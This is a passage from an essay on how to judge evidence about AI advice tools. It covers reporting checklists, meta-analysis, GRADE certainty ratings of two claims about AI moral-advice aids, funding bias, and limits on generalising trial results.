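Readers also need to know what researchers did. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) is the latest version of a checklist, first published in 1996, for reports of randomised trials. It covers, among other things, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they changed the outcomes after the trial began. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds items about the AI system, such as which version people used and what errors it made.

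The newest checklist for chatbot studies is the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). The collaborative had found 137 early studies of chatbot health advice, and fewer than 40% gave basic details like the date of the test or the number of prompts. Researchers who follow the checklist report these details, along with the exact model version, the full prompts and replies, any harmful answers, and the funder's role. The checklist does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, so researchers who run those also need the older checklists.

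A study can follow the CHART reporting checklist completely and still provide no evidence about people. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes a study that used the checklist to report on chatbots' answers but enrolled no patients.

There appears to be no equivalent for moral advice, although one CHART item would be especially valuable there. Researchers who follow it define the standard by which they judged an answer successful, which in health is often a clinical guideline. Those who study moral advice would have to state whether they meant agreement with ethicists, fit with the user's values or something else.

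### Combining the results

In a systematic review, researchers set a question, search for every study that bears on it, and judge all the studies by the same rules. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers can also combine the results in a meta-analysis. The simplest kind gives each result dᵢ a weight based on its standard error SEᵢ:

combined result = Σwᵢdᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ².

Suppose three trials find that an aid cuts mistaken decisions by 6, 4 and 4 percentage points, with standard errors of 4, 3 and 2.5. None is conclusive on its own. The combined reduction is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.8, so the aid probably works. Now suppose an unpublished fourth trial found that the aid increased mistaken decisions by 5 points, with a standard error of 3. Including it would cut the combined benefit to 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 5.0, and the result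 would be inconclusive.

Research on AI in education has had this problem on a large scale. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 14 of these meta-analyses by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor. O'Neill found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Some of the underlying studies had hardly tested AI. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students with no study sessions. Two-thirds of the calls for papers in the field had specifically invited research on AI's benefits. The 14 meta-analyses had still been cited more than 3,000 times.

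Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis who joined the critique, objected to asking whether AI in education works. She likened it to asking whether maths teaching works, since the answer depends on how people do it. A meta-analysis that combined studies of Socratic questioners, group mediators and flattering chatbots would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

### How GRADE works

Reviewers need a way to say how far their findings can be trusted. The most widely used method is GRADE, according to *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*. Guyatt, who coined the term "evidence-based medicine", helped develop GRADE.

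Raters choose the outcomes that matter, then judge the certainty of the evidence for each one separately. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, by Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, defines four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. High certainty means the true effect is very probably close to the estimate. Very low certainty means the true effect is probably quite different from the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the treatment fails.

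Raters also have to decide what they are rating. They could rate their certainty that an aid reduces mistakes at all, or that it reduces them enough to be worth using. The same trials might give high certainty in the first claim and low certainty in the second. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and other evidence about treatments starts at low certainty, as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains. Raters then look for five problems, each of which can lower the rating by one level, or by more if severe.

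*Risk of bias* covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting recruiters see the next assignment. *Inconsistency* means results differ and nobody can explain why. If an aid helped families in Leeds and harmed families in Lyon, the average effect would be of little use in either city. *Indirectness* means the studies answer a different question from the one the raters are asking, perhaps because they tested a different group of people or measured a surrogate outcome. A trial of GPT-4o is indirect evidence about the models people use now.

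*Imprecision* means too few people took part, so the interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions. *Publication bias* is the suspicion that disappointing studies are missing. According to Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, raters can also lower the rating one level when two smaller problems occur together.

Good non-randomised studies can earn a higher certainty rating. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* gives three reasons for raising it: a very large effect, a larger effect at higher doses, and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than created it. By GRADE's usual thresholds, more than doubling a risk can raise the rating one level, and multiplying it by more than five can raise it two. Front sleeping passed the first threshold in early studies of SIDS and the second in later ones. Raters who thought those studies sound could have raised the rating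 from low to moderate and eventually to high, without a trial that would have put babies at risk.

### Grading two claims

The ratings below are an exercise, not the result of a formal review. They cover two claims, first that AI advice changes people's judgments about invented moral dilemmas, and second that AI deliberation aids improve real moral decisions.

| | AI advice changes judgments | AI aids improve decisions |
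|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: randomised experiments | High: randomised experiments |
| Risk of bias | Some concern: one large study analysed only 41% of participants | Some concern: people usually knew what help they had received |
| Inconsistency | Little: the size varies more than the direction | Hard to judge: studies measured different things |
| Indirectness | Little for invented dilemmas | Down two levels: surrogate outcomes, and mostly invented cases |
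| Imprecision | Little: thousands of people took part | Down one level: few people made real moral decisions |
| Publication bias | Some concern: nobody has searched thoroughly for missing studies | Some concern: builders often tested their own systems |
| Rating | Moderate | Very low |

I rate the first claim down one level, from high to moderate, for risk of bias and publication bias together. Another rater might reasonably leave it at high, because so many teams have found that people's answers shift. If the claim also covered real decisions, I would rate it low, because the donation experiment involved a real moral choice and found no clear difference, and the UK AI Security Institute's trial was about personal problems.

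Raising the first rating would be fairly cheap. Several teams could register the same experiment, run it on a range of current models and include everyone they assigned in the analysis. But this would be a poor use of money, because people could be more certain that advice changes minds and still not know whether to use it.

The second rating is very low mainly because researchers have not measured the outcome. The dementia trial would support only the narrower claim that one aid reduces mistaken decisions about a parent's care. The rating for that claim would start at high and might fall to moderate if the evidence came from a single sound trial. A second trial by an unconnected team in another country could raise it again. The general claim may never deserve a high rating because it is too broad, like the claim that medicines improve health, which nobody would try to grade.

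GRADE also can't settle whether making fewer factual mistakes is enough to make a decision better. Raters decide that when they choose the outcomes.

### How fast causal evidence accumulates

Research on AI in education gives some idea of how long better ratings might take. By the end of June 2026, a Stanford database held 1,686 papers on AI in schools and related settings. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that 52 of them (3%) provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

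More than 52 papers tried to test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest batch, 201 (about a quarter) were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups that formed without random assignment. An AI model and then human reviewers checked these 201 against the review's standards, and 32 (about a sixth) passed.

Strong studies are appearing faster. The database's first review covered papers published up to September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and found 20 strong ones. The other 32 appeared in the next nine months. The economist David Deming (2026) describes a similar increase in *The education of an AI skeptic*. He had found only a few good studies by January 2026, but by November he had read more than 75, mostly randomised trials.

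Long-term evidence has grown much more slowly. In the first review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that much of the research took place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment. In the update, some students still did better on tests three days to a week later, but Walker and colleagues could not say whether any gains last longer. A one-year follow-up takes at least a year, even if more researchers can complete more short experiments in that time. If the dementia trial started in January 2027 and spent a year recruiting families, its last interviews would be in early 2029.

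Education should also be easier to study than moral deliberation, because schools have classes to randomise and exams that most people accept. Even there, the results depended heavily on which outcome was measured. In one exploratory analysis, American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote alone. Other students reported a better experience with AI but learned no more.

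### Who produces the evidence

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies with others. Industry-funded studies were about 1.3 times as likely to report that the product worked. They were no worse on most standard measures of bias and had better blinding, so checking the methods alone would not have explained the difference in results.

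Part of the reason is probably the choice of comparison. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. The same two drugs could produce opposite results depending on which maker paid for the trial. A company can get a favourable result by testing the rival drug at a poorly chosen dose. Similarly, a chatbot's maker could compare it with a dull leaflet or a badly instructed rival model.

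Companies can also choose what to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51%.

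Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies had to send them all to the regulator. No regulator seems to hold a similar record of companies' tests of chatbot advice. Developers also have the conversation logs, decide who may study them, and can withdraw a model during someone else's trial.

Most experiments on AI moral advice have come from universities, and the largest trial of personal advice came from a government institute, so developer funding is not yet the main reason to doubt the results. Developers have also published unwelcome findings. Anthropic's researchers helped report that users liked some of the riskier Claude conversations more than the average conversation. But outsiders can't check such findings without access to the conversations.

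Independent researchers have interests too. An academic who has built an aid wants it to work, and a critic of AI may gain more attention from an alarming result than from a dull one. In psychotherapy research, studies tend to favour the treatment their authors believe in. It would help if a developer supplied the model and the logs, while a separate team registered the trial, held the data and had a contractual right to publish whatever it found.

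### Whether a result holds elsewhere

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that even a perfect trial shows only that something worked in the group that took part. To conclude that it will work elsewhere, people need to know what other conditions have to be in place, and they can seldom learn this from the trial itself.

*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, uses the example of class sizes. In the 1980s a large randomised trial in Tennessee found that young children learned more in smaller classes. In 1996 California began paying schools to shrink their classes, almost all at once across the state. Schools had to hire many teachers who weren't fully qualified and take over rooms they had used for other things. Evaluators could not find a clear gain from the smaller classes. The schools in the Tennessee trial had enough teachers and rooms, which Cartwright and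 Hardie call support factors.

Home help is one support factor for the dementia aid. Suppose the aid prevents mistakes only by telling families about help they can get, and lowers the rate of mistakes among those families by 10 percentage points. The average benefit is then 10 points times the share of families who can get help. A trial in a city where half of families can get it would find a benefit of 5 points, but in a rural area where only a tenth can, the benefit would be 1 point. Even a flawless city trial could therefore be a bad guide for the rural hospital.

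GRADE raters can lower a rating for indirectness in such a case, but only if someone notices that home help matters. More trials do not solve this by themselves, because ten trials in similar cities would give similar results that don't hold in the countryside. I think Cartwright is right about this, and that it is a reason to study why an aid works. Trials are still needed, because without the city trial the rural hospital would not know whether the aid worked anywhere.

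### When evidence turns into rules

A second criticism comes from inside medicine. In *Evidence based medicine: a movement in crisis?* (2014), Trisha Greenhalgh, Jeremy Howick and Neal Maskrey argue that the movement had done much good but that its methods had begun to crowd out judgment. They cite an audit of 18 patients admitted to a hospital in one day with a total of 44 diagnoses. The relevant national guidelines ran to 3,679 pages, about 122 hours of reading.

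Many guidelines deal with one disease at a time, but older patients often have several. Computer prompts and targets can also push a doctor to follow a rule that does not suit the patient. In one of the article's examples, a 74-year-old woman takes a high dose of a statin because a guideline recommends it, then gets muscle pains that keep her from exercise and hobbies. Greenhalgh and her colleagues also complain that companies shape the evidence by defining diseases and choosing outcomes, and that large trials can make trivial benefits look important.

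These objections may be even stronger for moral advice. Imagine a trial finds an aid useful on average, and a hospital then requires staff to consult it before reporting a colleague. The pharmacist knows about the sick child and thinks the aid has misjudged the case, but must explain in writing why they ignored it, so following the recommendation is safer for their career. The hospital would have used evidence about an average to encourage deference, and made it harder for the pharmacist to take responsibility for the decision.

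Greenhalgh and her colleagues want to keep trials, but they also want doctors to apply the evidence with the particular patient in mind, and patients to share in the decision. Judgment without evidence has a bad record too. Doctors used to bleed patients with leeches and advise parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. A hospital could respect both points by offering the aid without recording who used it or whether they took its advice.

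Some philosophers object to ranking study designs at all. A trial can measure how much difference something made, but other designs are better for finding out what happened during a conversation or why someone's values changed. GRADE's starting levels are also conventions. Nobody has proved that a flaw in a trial should lower the rating by one level rather than half a level, and careful raters can disagree. Still, readers can use the table above to find where they disagree with me, which they couldn't do if I gave a verdict without explaining it.

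### What interviews and mechanisms add

Interviews can reveal effects that nobody thought to measure. A daughter might say that she used the aid mainly to rehearse telling her father about the move, or that she hid the conversation from her brother because she was ashamed of it. Thirty interviews can't show how common secrecy is or whether the aid caused it, but researchers could add a question about it to the next trial. Reviewers can use GRADE-CERQual, a companion to GRADE, to judge such findings by the quality of the studies, how well the data support the finding, and how rich and relevant to the question the data are.

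Evidence about mechanisms shows how a treatment produces its effect. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause normally requires both this evidence and statistics. A plausible mechanism is more useful when researchers test it, and can be dangerous on its own. Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts so that they would not choke on vomit, but this position raises the risk of sudden infant death.

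Suppose the dementia aid is meant to work by telling families about home help. Families who already knew about it should then benefit much less, and the researchers can check this because they recorded everyone's beliefs at the start. If those families benefit as much as the others, the aid must work in some other way, and the rural hospital should not dismiss it just because there is little home help nearby.
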